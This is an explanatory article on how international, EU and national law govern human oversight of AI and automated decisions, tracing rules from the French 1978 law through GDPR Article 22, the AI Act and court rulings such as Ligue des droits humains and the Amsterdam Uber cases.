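# How international, EU and national rules combine to govern human oversight of AI

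## What human oversight means in law, and which kinds of rules govern it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the set of arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop an AI system, or review its decisions. In Europe, software companies and the employers, banks and public authorities that use their products have legal duties to provide it. A French data law of 1978 contains an early rule of this kind. Legislators, courts, regulators and standards bodies have since added many more, including the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), known as the AI Act. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are classified by what they do or by the regulated product they belong to. Several of these rules can apply to one system at once, although they differ in legal force and in what they mean by oversight.

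### Definitions

The AI Act does not expressly define human oversight. In *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, the French jurists Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024) regretted this omission, which they attributed to the concept being still immature and varying with the setting. They found three elements of oversight in different parts of the Act, namely understanding the system, monitoring it continuously and intervening in it directly. From these they built their own definition, in which an overseer is a natural person with the competence, training and authority to supervise a system throughout its life, interpret its outputs and give it orders, including the order to stop.

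The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, has also published working definitions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that oversight needs at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. Oversight is "meaningful" if the person's involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality. It is "effective" if it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. The two terms overlap considerably. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that the person intervenes by overriding, suspending or disregarding an output, especially one that is wrong, biased or inappropriate. The checklist also warns against using oversight to compensate for a bad system, and says that owners should not put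 software into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

An EU expert group described three forms of oversight in its 2019 guidelines, under the heading *Human Agency and Oversight*. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the running system and can step in, but does not approve each decision. Both terms had long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system. For example, a town council exercises command when it rejects a fraud-detection program because of its likely effect on poor households, even if no council member has seen any of the program's outputs.

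These phrases are imprecise. The expert group's wording for "on the loop" also covers intervention during the system's design. Out-Law, a legal news service, paraphrases "in the loop" as intervention at every stage of an AI system's life, which differs from intervention in every decision.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, based on what happens if the person does nothing. It develops a distinction that Laux had sketched in earlier work. Human involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without it, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. In the paper's example, if a car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, the driver's part in the lane change is constitutive. If the same car picks its own route around a traffic jam and the driver may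 overrule it, the driver's part in the routing is corrective.

The test separates arrangements that look almost alike. On a well-known scale of automation, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. The scale treats this as one more step up, but Baum and Laux see a change in kind, because when the operator is inattentive, the level 5 system waits and the level 6 system acts. A compulsory signature therefore counts as constitutive, even if signing has become routine.

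Corrective involvement also varies in timing. An operator at a live dashboard can still stop a decision. An auditor who reads the logs once a week can improve later decisions but cannot stop those that have already taken effect. Automatic emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to intervene, so the driver can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight proper is always corrective, because an overseer has to stand outside the process, prepared and in a position to reduce its risks substantially. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those reached without meaningful human involvement. Its wording seems to require a human step before a decision takes effect. Article 14 of the AI Act, under which people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively,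 requires on their reading a person who can intervene in the process. An official who clicks "approve" on every file can therefore be part of the process without overseeing it. One person may both take part in the process and oversee it, but then has to criticise it from the inside, and Baum and Laux recommend a second, independent overseer at a higher level.

This is a proposal about how to use words, not an interpretation of the AI Act's own terms. In legal usage, "human oversight" is wider and commonly includes the official who must confirm each decision, provided that the official really examines the case.

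Whether that examination is real depends largely on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output. For example, a caseworker may accept a recommendation because a computer produced it, even though the documents in the file point the other way. The EDPS considers such a process equivalent in effect to an automated one, no matter who signs the decision. It recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. This is practical advice, and the EDPS expressly offered no legal interpretation.

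### The kinds of legal source

A duty of oversight can come from a treaty, legislation, a court or a non-binding document. The table lists the main kinds of rules as they operate in the EU.

| Source | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, sometimes with international organisations | The parties that ratify it | For the EU treaties, the Commission and the courts; for others, mostly the parties themselves |
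| EU regulation | Usually the European Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Everyone within its scope, in all member states | National authorities and courts, in some fields the Commission |
| EU directive | As for a regulation | Member states, as to the result | The Commission against states; national authorities and courts under the national law that carries it out |
| National statute | A national parliament | Those subject to that state's law | National authorities and courts |
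| Judgment | A court | The parties; the EU Court's interpretation of EU law also binds national courts | Courts and national enforcement bodies |
| Delegated act | The Commission, under a power in an EU law | Those whom the underlying law binds | The same bodies as for the underlying law |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | Nobody; its use is voluntary | Nobody |
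| Regulator's guidance | A supervisory authority | Nobody directly | Nobody; the authority enforces the law behind it |
| Non-binding principles | International organisations, governments, expert groups | Nobody | Nobody |

The EU treaties come before all other EU law, because the EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* calls this the principle of conferral. The EU's treaties with the outside world are a separate category, which includes the AI Convention. The Council of Europe, a different organisation with more members than the EU, opened that convention for signature in 2024.

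A regulation applies in every member state without a national law to implement it. A directive sets a result but lets each state choose how to achieve it. The state must then write that result into its own law, generally within about two years, a step called transposition. The European Commission may open infringement proceedings against a state that fails to do this. A worker whose right to a human review comes from a directive will therefore normally rely on a national statute, and its wording may differ from that of other member states' statutes.

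Judgments matter because the legislation leaves so much open. A national court that is unsure what an EU rule means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the Court's answer as a preliminary ruling. In *Costa v Enel judgment*, written for the European Parliament's research service, Mańko (2024) counted the binding force of the Court's case law among the EU's most fundamental constitutional doctrines.

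Delegated acts let the Commission supplement or amend non-essential elements of a law without a new legislative procedure. This power comes from Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, as EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* summary notes. Parliament and the Council can revoke it.

Harmonised standards, guidance and principles are soft law. They are not binding, but they shape how people write and interpret binding rules. Private bodies draw up standards by consensus among interested parties, and readers usually have to pay for the text. Ho-Dac and Martinez conclude that the legislature, not a standard, should settle whether a machine may decide alone in a given field, because this is a political choice that affects fundamental rights. A standard may refine the legal duty or make it stricter, but may not weaken it.

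Guidance can be more detailed than legislation usually is. The EDPS checklist suggests limiting each operator's workload per shift, having a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, and planting errors to test whether operators are still paying attention. The EDPS did not design the checklist as a formal test of compliance. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, likewise says its oversight guide is not legally binding and serves as support until harmonised standards are ready.

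A source's legal rank does not determine how strict its duties are, so a binding regulation may contain a weaker duty than a voluntary standard. Ho-Dac and Martinez grade the strength of a duty by its verb, from "must" through "should" to "may", and by whether the rule can be applied as written or those it addresses must work out the details.

### How the rules combine

Under the principle of primacy, EU law prevails over conflicting national law. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice held that national provisions cannot override European law, "however framed". *Union Law and its Effects in the National Legal Systems* (Lenaerts, Van Nuffel and Corthaut, 2021) traces how the Court extended this principle from the treaties to legislation made under them, and how EU law came to prevail, in the Court's view, even over national constitutional principles. A court must try to interpret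 a national rule consistently with EU law before setting it aside, and may set it aside only to the extent of the conflict.

Direct effect determines whether a person can rely on an EU rule in a national court. According to the textbook chapter *The Nature and Effect of EU Law*, the rule has to be binding and sufficiently clear, precise and unconditional. A person can rely on a directive against the state ("vertical" direct effect) but not against another private party ("horizontal" direct effect), although the Court has increasingly qualified that limit. If a state misses the deadline for implementing a directive that gives workers a clear right to human review, a city employee may be able to invoke the directive against the city, but a courier for a private company generally cannot invoke it against the company and has to look to national law.

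A state's freedom to set its own rules depends on the degree of harmonisation. Under minimum harmonisation, EU law sets a floor and states may protect people more strongly. Under full harmonisation, states may not go below or above the common rule. The label on an act does not always show which applies. The AI Act's title contains the words "harmonised rules", but a national legislature cannot tell from that alone which further oversight duties it may impose. According to Lenaerts and colleagues, this depends on the act's aims and object. Where an act leaves a matter open, a state may regulate it as long as the national rule does not undermine those aims.

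When two EU acts conflict, the higher-ranking one prevails. The treaties and fundamental rights rank above international agreements that the EU has concluded, those agreements above legislation, and legislation above delegated acts. A regulation does not outrank a directive merely because it is a regulation. Between provisions of equal rank, the later prevails over the earlier and the specific over the general. According to Lenaerts and colleagues, this applies only if the later or more specific provision is meant to limit or replace the other. Two oversight duties that merely cover the same subject therefore both remain in force.

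Legislators often specify in an act how it relates to other laws. A "without prejudice" clause leaves another law as it stands. If an act on recruitment software applies "without prejudice to" data protection law, an employer has to comply with both and cannot argue that the newer, more specialised act has replaced the older law.

An opening clause lets member states set their own rules on a point within an EU regulation. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the AI Act's oversight provision, contains one. A deployer, which is anyone using an AI system under their own authority in a professional activity, may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it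 disproportionate. Member states can therefore differ on whether the same system needs two human checkers.

The presumption of conformity connects voluntary standards to binding law. When the Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. This gives providers a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is voluntary. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The presumption has limits, and a provider can still prove compliance in another way.

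### Gap, duplication and contradiction

Rules from so many sources can fail together even if each is sensible by itself. The following cases are invented.

A gap arises when no rule covers a case. For example, suppose one law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, and another requires oversight for a list of high-risk uses. An electricity company's software recommends which new customers should pay a deposit, and an employee looks briefly at each recommendation before confirming it. The first law doesn't apply because the employee's brief look means the machine isn't deciding alone, and the second doesn't apply because deposits are not on its list. No rule therefore requires the employee to be trained or to have time to disagree. Primacy doesn't help because no rules conflict, but a national parliament could fill the gap if EU law allows it.

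Duplication occurs when two rules separately impose the same requirement. For example, a hospital that uses software to sort emergency patients might be required by both a product safety law and a patient data law to appoint a trained supervisor, document the training and report to an authority. The hospital would appoint one nurse to meet both requirements, but it would keep two files in different formats and answer to two inspectors. Patients would still have the protection of only one supervisor.

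Two rules contradict each other when it is impossible to obey both. For example, a law on border technology might require an agency to record the name of every officer who overrides the system and keep the record for five years, while a law on staff data requires the agency to delete such records after six months. If the first is an EU regulation and the second a national statute, the regulation prevails. If both are EU acts of equal rank, the agency has to work out whether one was meant to displace the other, and a "without prejudice" clause in the border law may rule that out.

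## The first rules against decisions by machine alone, 1978 to 2018

### The French law of 1978

In *Minding the machine* (2000), Bygrave traced the rules against fully automated decisions to a French law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and civil liberties. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains the law's final text. Article 2 covers decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. Courts may not base such a decision on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private bodies may not base such a decision on that processing alone.

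Because of the word "alone", a housing office could use a computer-made personality profile if its decision also had some other basis. A French judge could not use one even as one factor among several, so even careful human review would not have made its use lawful. Article 2 does not mention a human reviewer or specify how much the other basis must contribute. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law also created an independent supervisory commission, the CNIL, which still enforces French data protection law.

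Bygrave quotes two concerns that the European Commission raised when it proposed such a rule for the whole Community. In 1990 the Commission warned that people would lose their influence on decisions if powerful institutions judged them only by their "data shadow", the profile built from their records. In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks objective and incontrovertible, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second concern is automation bias, and a ban on decisions by machine alone does little about it if any human signature is enough to escape the ban. The rule has had this problem ever since.

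### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

The rule spread slowly at first. In 1981 the Council of Europe opened Convention 108, a data protection treaty, for signature. Its *Explanatory Report* noted that many decisions about people were based on computer files, such as payroll and medical records, but said only that those in charge of the files should keep good data and guard against misuse. Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992 passed rules similar to the French one. Bygrave counted fewer than a handful of countries with such a rule before the EU acted.

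The EU did so in Article 15 of Directive 95/46, the Data Protection Directive of 1995. The Commission's first draft had stayed close to the French wording. The final version told member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions, and Bygrave broke it down into four conditions:

- someone, or some system, makes a decision about a person;
- the decision has legal effects for that person or significantly affects them;
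- it rests solely on automated data processing;
- the processing is meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

The right applied only if every condition was met. For example, Article 15 did not cover a cash machine refusing money because the account was empty, since this did not evaluate anyone's character, whereas a bank's automated analysis of the same customer's payment history did evaluate the person. Bygrave argued against reading "solely" literally, because humans write every program and the right would then never apply. He took the word to mean that no person actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if someone formally signs the decision.

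Article 15 had two exceptions. A law could authorise automated decisions if it protected the person's legitimate interests. A company could automate decisions about entering into or performing a contract if it granted the person's request or took suitable protective measures, such as letting the person put their point of view. The Commission had illustrated this idea in 1992 with credit scoring, where a lender could approve loans by machine but might have to wait for a "flesh and blood" study before refusing one. Bygrave objected that a granted request can also harm the applicant. Software that ignores part of someone's circumstances may offer them a loan on worse terms than they could have had, and they may never find out.

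Because a directive leaves the means to each state, countries adopted the right in different forms. Belgium prohibited the decisions outright. Norway, which applies EU data protection law without being a member state, gave people a right to object, so companies could decide by machine until someone did. Bygrave considered both approaches compatible with Article 15. He also thought that a successful objection required the company only to review its criteria critically, not to change them. Courts seem to have rarely applied the provision. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, looked for case law on it and found none.

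### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

The GDPR replaced the directive on 25 May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The most detailed official commentary is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251, 2017) from the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an advisory body that brought together the national data protection authorities.

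Article 22 is in one respect wider than the 1995 rule, because it mentions profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, only as something that automated processing may include. In the Working Party's example, a system that fines drivers purely on speed camera evidence makes automated decisions without necessarily profiling anyone. It would be profiling drivers if it also tracked their driving habits over time and set the fine accordingly.

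A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority denies housing benefit or a company cancels a contract. The new word "similarly" means that other effects must be comparably significant to count. Refusing an online credit application or rejecting a job applicant can meet this threshold. In the Working Party's view, most targeted advertising does not, although repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty might.

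If a decision meets these conditions, the organisation needs one of three exceptions in Article 22(2):

- **Contract.** The automated decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. It is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work. The Working Party accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions the detection of fraud and tax evasion.
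- **Consent.** The person has explicitly agreed.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. Article 22 does not list them, but the Working Party treats the same three rights as the minimum. It expects the reviewer to have the authority and capability to change the decision and to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the person adds.

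A human can therefore be involved before or after the decision. Someone who takes a real part before the decision keeps it outside Article 22, a role Baum and Laux call constitutive. When Article 22 does apply, someone who reviews the decision afterwards, at the affected person's request, serves as a safeguard, which they call a corrective role.

Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. One of the three exceptions must still apply, and the person must also have explicitly consented to the use of that data, or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place either way. For example, an insurer that needs automation to perform its contracts cannot rely on that need alone if its software uses medical records.

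Other articles oblige the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions, meaningfully explain the logic involved and describe the likely consequences. The preamble also mentions an explanation of the individual decision, which Article 22 omits, and states that such measures should not concern children. The Working Party does not read this as an absolute ban, because Article 22 does not distinguish between children and adults, but it advises that organisations should generally not rely on the article's exceptions to justify such decisions about children.

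### How Germany, France and the Netherlands used the opening clause

The exception for decisions authorised by law, Article 22(2)(b), is an opening clause, which means each member state can choose where to allow decisions by machine alone, as long as its law protects the people affected. Three national laws that took effect in 2018 used the clause in very different ways.

Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect together with the GDPR, makes a narrow exception for decisions on benefits under insurance contracts. An insurer may decide by machine if it grants the request. It may also do so when it applies binding fee scales for medical treatment, but if it then refuses part of the claim, it must offer human intervention and a chance to state one's view and contest the result. The first permission revives an assumption from 1995 that Bygrave had objected to, namely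 that people who get what they asked for need no protection. Since 2017, German administrative law has also let authorities issue fully automated decisions if a law permits it and the authority has no discretion.

In France, Joissains (2018), in *Protection des données personnelles*, proposed a new version of the 1978 rule to the Senate's law committee, with exceptions that included the GDPR's own for contract and consent. The law Parliament passed in May 2018 also allows algorithms alone to make individual decisions in much of public administration. The software may not use sensitive data, and the authority must control it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it worked in their case. An authority may not decide an administrative appeal by machine alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviewed the law before it took effect, added that an authority may not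 rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control.

France kept its stricter 1978 rule for courts, with small changes of wording. No court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The justice ministry later described the rule this way in an answer about software that reuses published judgments, which the Assemblée nationale published. Joissains's draft would instead have barred judgments based on profiling as the GDPR defines it.

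Article 40 of the Netherlands' GDPR implementation act lifts the restriction where automated decisions are necessary to meet a legal obligation or perform a task in the public interest, but not where they are based on profiling. An agency may therefore let software calculate child benefit from a fixed formula, but it cannot use this exception to let software refuse the benefit because an applicant resembles people who committed fraud. Organisations that use the exception must take suitable protective measures, and those that are not public authorities meet this duty if they provide the three safeguards of GDPR Article 22(3).

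The same regulation therefore permits different things in the three countries. The French exception covers far more public decisions than section 37 does, but imposes a demanding duty to explain them. The Dutch exception applies to private companies as well as authorities, but excludes profiling, the technique that worried the drafters of 1978. A company that operates in all three countries cannot tell from Article 22 alone which of its decisions need human involvement.

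### The police directive and the modernised Convention 108

When police forces and prosecutors process data to prevent or prosecute crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. The EU adopted both on the same day in 2016. Article 11 of the directive obliges member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. Unlike the GDPR, it makes no exception for consent or contract, but it also requires fewer safeguards, naming only human intervention as the minimum. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

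Member states had to write Article 11 into national law, and the French version shows the influence of the 1978 law. Forteza (2018), in *Protection des données personnelles*, drafted a text for the National Assembly's law committee that again bars courts from basing judgments of behaviour on automated personality assessments. For all other decisions, it bars relying solely on processing that evaluates or predicts personal aspects, though the 1978 law did not mention prediction.

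The Council of Europe also revised its treaty in 2018. Article 9 of the revised treaty, *Convention 108+*, gives everyone a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This requires less than Article 22 of the GDPR. The organisation has to hear the person, but Article 9 does not expressly require it to involve a human in the decision or to rely on an exception. According to the explanatory report, people should be able to argue, for example, that the data are wrong or that a profile does not fit their situation. The right does not apply if a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.

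The modernised convention has not entered into force. It needs 38 ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026) reported the 34th on 15 May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) shows no further ratifications in November, and the lists for September and October show none either. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists Germany and France as having ratified, and the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as having only signed. A few states, including Norway and Estonia, have declared that they apply the new text provisionally.

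### When human involvement is meaningful

All the European rules since 1995 depend on the word "solely", and none of them defines it. WP251 explained the word for the GDPR, and the Working Party considered its guidance relevant to the police directive too. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

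The Working Party says that to count as human involvement, oversight of the decision has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A junior clerk who may only forward the software's result lacks the authority, and a manager who may overrule it but does not understand the file lacks the competence. The Working Party also tells organisations to record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of their processing. Organisations may have to carry out this assessment even when a decision is only partly automated.

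An inspector applying the test can check from a job description whether a caseworker has the power to overrule the software. It is harder to tell whether the caseworker has any actual influence, because someone who agrees with every recommendation may be inattentive or may be working with good software. WP251 sets no minimum time per case and no expected rate of disagreement.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but they are influential because regulators wrote them. The Working Party adopted the final version in February 2018, three months before the GDPR began to apply, when companies were preparing for it and had no case law to consult. In May 2018 the European Data Protection Board succeeded the Working Party and endorsed WP251 at its first meeting. The national authorities that sit on the Board also investigate complaints and impose fines, so a company that reads "solely" more narrowly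 than WP251 does can expect its regulator to disagree. The company can still take the dispute to court, which can consider the guidelines but does not have to follow them.

### Prohibition or right

Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22(1) prohibits these decisions or only lets people object to them. Suppose a university rejects 5,000 applicants by software, no exception applies, and 40 of them complain. If Article 22(1) is a prohibition, all 5,000 rejections are unlawful, and the authority can act without a complaint. If it is a right that people must invoke, the university must reconsider only the 40 cases and may leave the rest.

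The text partly supports the second reading. Article 22 uses the word "right" and appears in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals, next to the right to object, which people have to exercise. Its predecessor allowed the Norwegian model. The legislature could also have written an explicit prohibition, as it did in the police directive adopted the same day. In practice, a prohibition also covers decisions that the people concerned are happy with.

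The Working Party took the first view, that the article is a prohibition. The preamble says that such decisions "should be allowed" in the three exceptional cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. A prohibition also protects people automatically, including those who never learn that a machine decided about them. An exception for explicit consent would have little purpose if organisations could decide by machine anyway until someone objected. People covered by an exception can already demand human intervention and contest the result, so a right to object would give everyone else hardly any more protection than that. These points about the article's structure seem stronger than the argument from the word "right", because a prohibition can also be expressed as a right not to be treated in a certain way.

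In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition. That settled the point for the current wording. The Commission has since proposed to rewrite that wording, and the United Kingdom has replaced it in its own law.

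## How courts decided what counts as human involvement, 2017 to 2026

The regulators' 2018 guidelines explained when human involvement is meaningful, but only a court can give a binding answer. Courts addressed the question in disputes about airline passengers, teachers, drivers and borrowers. They applied different laws and did not arrive at a single test.

### Opinion 1/15 and airline passengers

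In July 2017, at the European Parliament's request, the Court of Justice examined a draft agreement between the EU and Canada. Airlines would have sent Canada their passenger name records (PNR), the data that travellers give when booking, such as itinerary and means of payment. Before each plane landed, Canadian authorities would have analysed the data with computer models and compared it with databases to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals.

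In Opinion 1/15 the Court reviewed the draft agreement with Canada mainly against the rights to private life and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks equally with the treaties. It noted that automated analyses of passenger data necessarily produce some errors because they apply preset models to unverified data. The draft already prohibited Canada from taking seriously harmful decisions about passengers solely by automated processing. The Court took this prohibition to mean that someone must individually re-examine every positive result, by non-automated means, before the authorities act against the passenger. The Court found that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted, partly because the draft allowed the transfer of sensitive data.

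The GDPR did not yet apply, so the Court based the requirement for human review directly on fundamental rights. A later law on passenger screening could therefore hardly omit that review. But the opinion gives little detail on how the reviewer should work.

### The French ruling on algorithms that revise their own rules

When the French parliament allowed public authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, a group of senators challenged the law before it took effect. They argued that officials would give up their judgement of individual cases, and that an authority using an algorithm that could learn would not know the rules behind its own decisions.

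The French Constitutional Council upheld the law on 12 June 2018, relying on the constitution and the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018). In its view, an authority keeps its powers as long as the algorithm only applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance. The Council also pointed to the law's limits on sensitive data and appeals, and to the authority's duty to state that it used an algorithm and, on request, to describe the algorithm's main characteristics. It concluded from this duty that an authority may not decide by an algorithm alone if a protected secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works.

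The Council limited the use of self-revising algorithms because an authority must be able to explain each decision in detail, and it cannot do so if the software has changed its own rules without the authority's control. The Council did not prohibit all machine learning, so a tax office could let software propose new criteria as long as the office controls and validates them. The decision does not specify how thorough that validation must be.

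The ruling also does not cover decisions in which an official plays some part. A French public report published on Vie publique, a government information site, notes that courts and researchers have questioned how substantive human intervention is in administrative decisions described as only "partially automated".

### Italian teachers and the principle of human control

Two Italian cases arose from a 2015 school reform, under which the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts. In the first case, secondary-school teachers had received posts far from home, in types of school where they had never worked. Lower-ranked colleagues hired a few weeks later received posts in their home provinces. The teachers complained that no official had assessed their situations and that nobody could tell them how the algorithm worked.

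They won in April 2019, in judgment *n. 2270* (2019) of the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), Italy's highest administrative court. The court found the procedure unlawful because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. But it held that sorting large numbers of applications by fixed rules without human intervention was consistent with the constitutional duty of good administration, since software is fast and excludes negligence or malice by officials.

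In this model, humans exercise control before and after the software makes a decision. Software cannot exercise discretion, so the authority must do so when it designs the rules, which must give an answer for every possible case. The authority must also keep testing and updating the algorithm. Afterwards, a judge must be able to review the whole process, from how the software was built to the data entered.

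The second case concerned teachers whom the ministry had transferred in 2016. A lower court had ruled for them partly because it thought computers could only assist officials. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) upheld the result but rejected this reasoning. It accepted that authorities could use algorithms even for discretionary decisions, but required that people be able to know and understand the algorithm, that the algorithm not discriminate, and that it not be the only basis for the decision. The process must include a human contribution capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision, a model the court called "human in the loop".

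The judgment assembled this principle from several levels of law:

- **EU legislation.** Article 22 of the GDPR supplied the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.
- **The EU Charter.** The right to good administration supported the duty to give reasons. The court cited it as Article 42, although it is Article 41.
- **A non-binding text.** The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics illustrated how hard it is to assign responsibility for what an autonomous machine does.
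- **Foreign case law.** The court mentioned *Loomis*, an American case about a computer-generated risk score in criminal sentencing, as a sign that the principle had global relevance.

National administrative law connects these sources. When a statute gives a public body a power, that body must remain answerable for how it uses the power, so it must be able to check the algorithm's results.

The principle is broader than the EU rule behind it, because Article 22 has exceptions and the judgment requires a human contribution in every case. The judgment also repeats the passage from April that encourages procedures leading directly to a final decision. The two statements are compatible if it is enough that an official can check and correct the results afterwards, but the phrase "human in the loop" suggests someone inside the process. The court did not have to resolve this, because the procedure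 failed for lack of transparency. The ministry had assumed that the algorithm operated lawfully, when it should have demonstrated this.

The Consiglio di Stato has since distinguished algorithmic decisions from algorithms that only support decisions left strictly to humans (judgment 4857/2025, quoted in Benelli, 2025, *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*). The second kind belongs to the traditional use of computers as an aid. This distinction is easy to apply if officials work independently of the software, but much harder if they nearly always follow it.

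### *Ligue des droits humains* and the reviewer's task

The EU has its own system for screening air passengers, under the PNR Directive of 2016. A Belgian human rights association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice. The directive already required staff to review each match individually by non-automated means, and prohibited the authorities from taking decisions with serious adverse effects solely because of automated processing.

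In June 2022 the Court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly in light of the Charter, as it had interpreted the Canadian draft. In 2018 and 2019, human review showed that the system was wrong about at least five out of every six people it flagged.

The Court therefore described the reviewers' work in much more detail than in Opinion 1/15. Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria. Reviewers must check whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the system discriminates. If they find no reasonable suspicion, they may not pass the match on. They must document the review so that others can verify that it was lawful. The authorities that receive a match must take the human review into account and, where appropriate, prefer its result to the automated one. In Baum and Laux's terms, this involvement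 is constitutive, because the police receive nothing until a person has confirmed the match.

The Court also held that the directive's reference to "pre-determined" criteria excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weight, without human intervention or review. It may be impossible to find out why such a system flagged a passenger. The reviewer would then have no reasons to check, and the passenger could not effectively exercise the Charter right to challenge the result in court.

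The Court of Justice went further than the French Conseil constitutionnel had in 2018. The Conseil restricted self-revising algorithms only where they are the exclusive basis of a decision. The Court of Justice excluded them even from a procedure in which a person reviews every match, so in its view human review does not make up for a system that the reviewer cannot understand.

### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

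The Amsterdam cases tested a company's claim that its staff had made the decision. Drivers from London, supported by a union, sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in the Netherlands. Four of them had lost their Uber accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only detected suspicious behaviour and that employees made the decisions. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021), this case depended mainly on the word "solely", unlike the drivers' other cases.

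Uber won in the first court. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of that judgment, two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated an account, and the judge accepted this as human intervention.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber described a procedure in which software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two employees then followed internal protocols that required them to analyse other facts as well. The court found this description insufficient because Uber had not explained how the employees had influenced these particular decisions, and nothing showed that it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

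WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber failed to show that its manual investigations were much more than a purely symbolic act. The court also had no examples or figures of cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and temporary block and the conversation then settled the outcome. As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, the standard came from the data protection authorities' guidelines, which are not binding. The court added that a company that relies on human involvement has to show what its employees actually did.

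The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is better evidence than a protocol, but the person conducting it may have no power to change the result.

This finding also affected his right to information, because the court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about a decision's logic only if the decision is solely automated. Metikoš criticises this reading as too narrow, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered such disclosure although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch approach, a company that adds a genuine reviewer avoids both the restriction on automated decisions and the Article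 15 duty to explain the algorithm.

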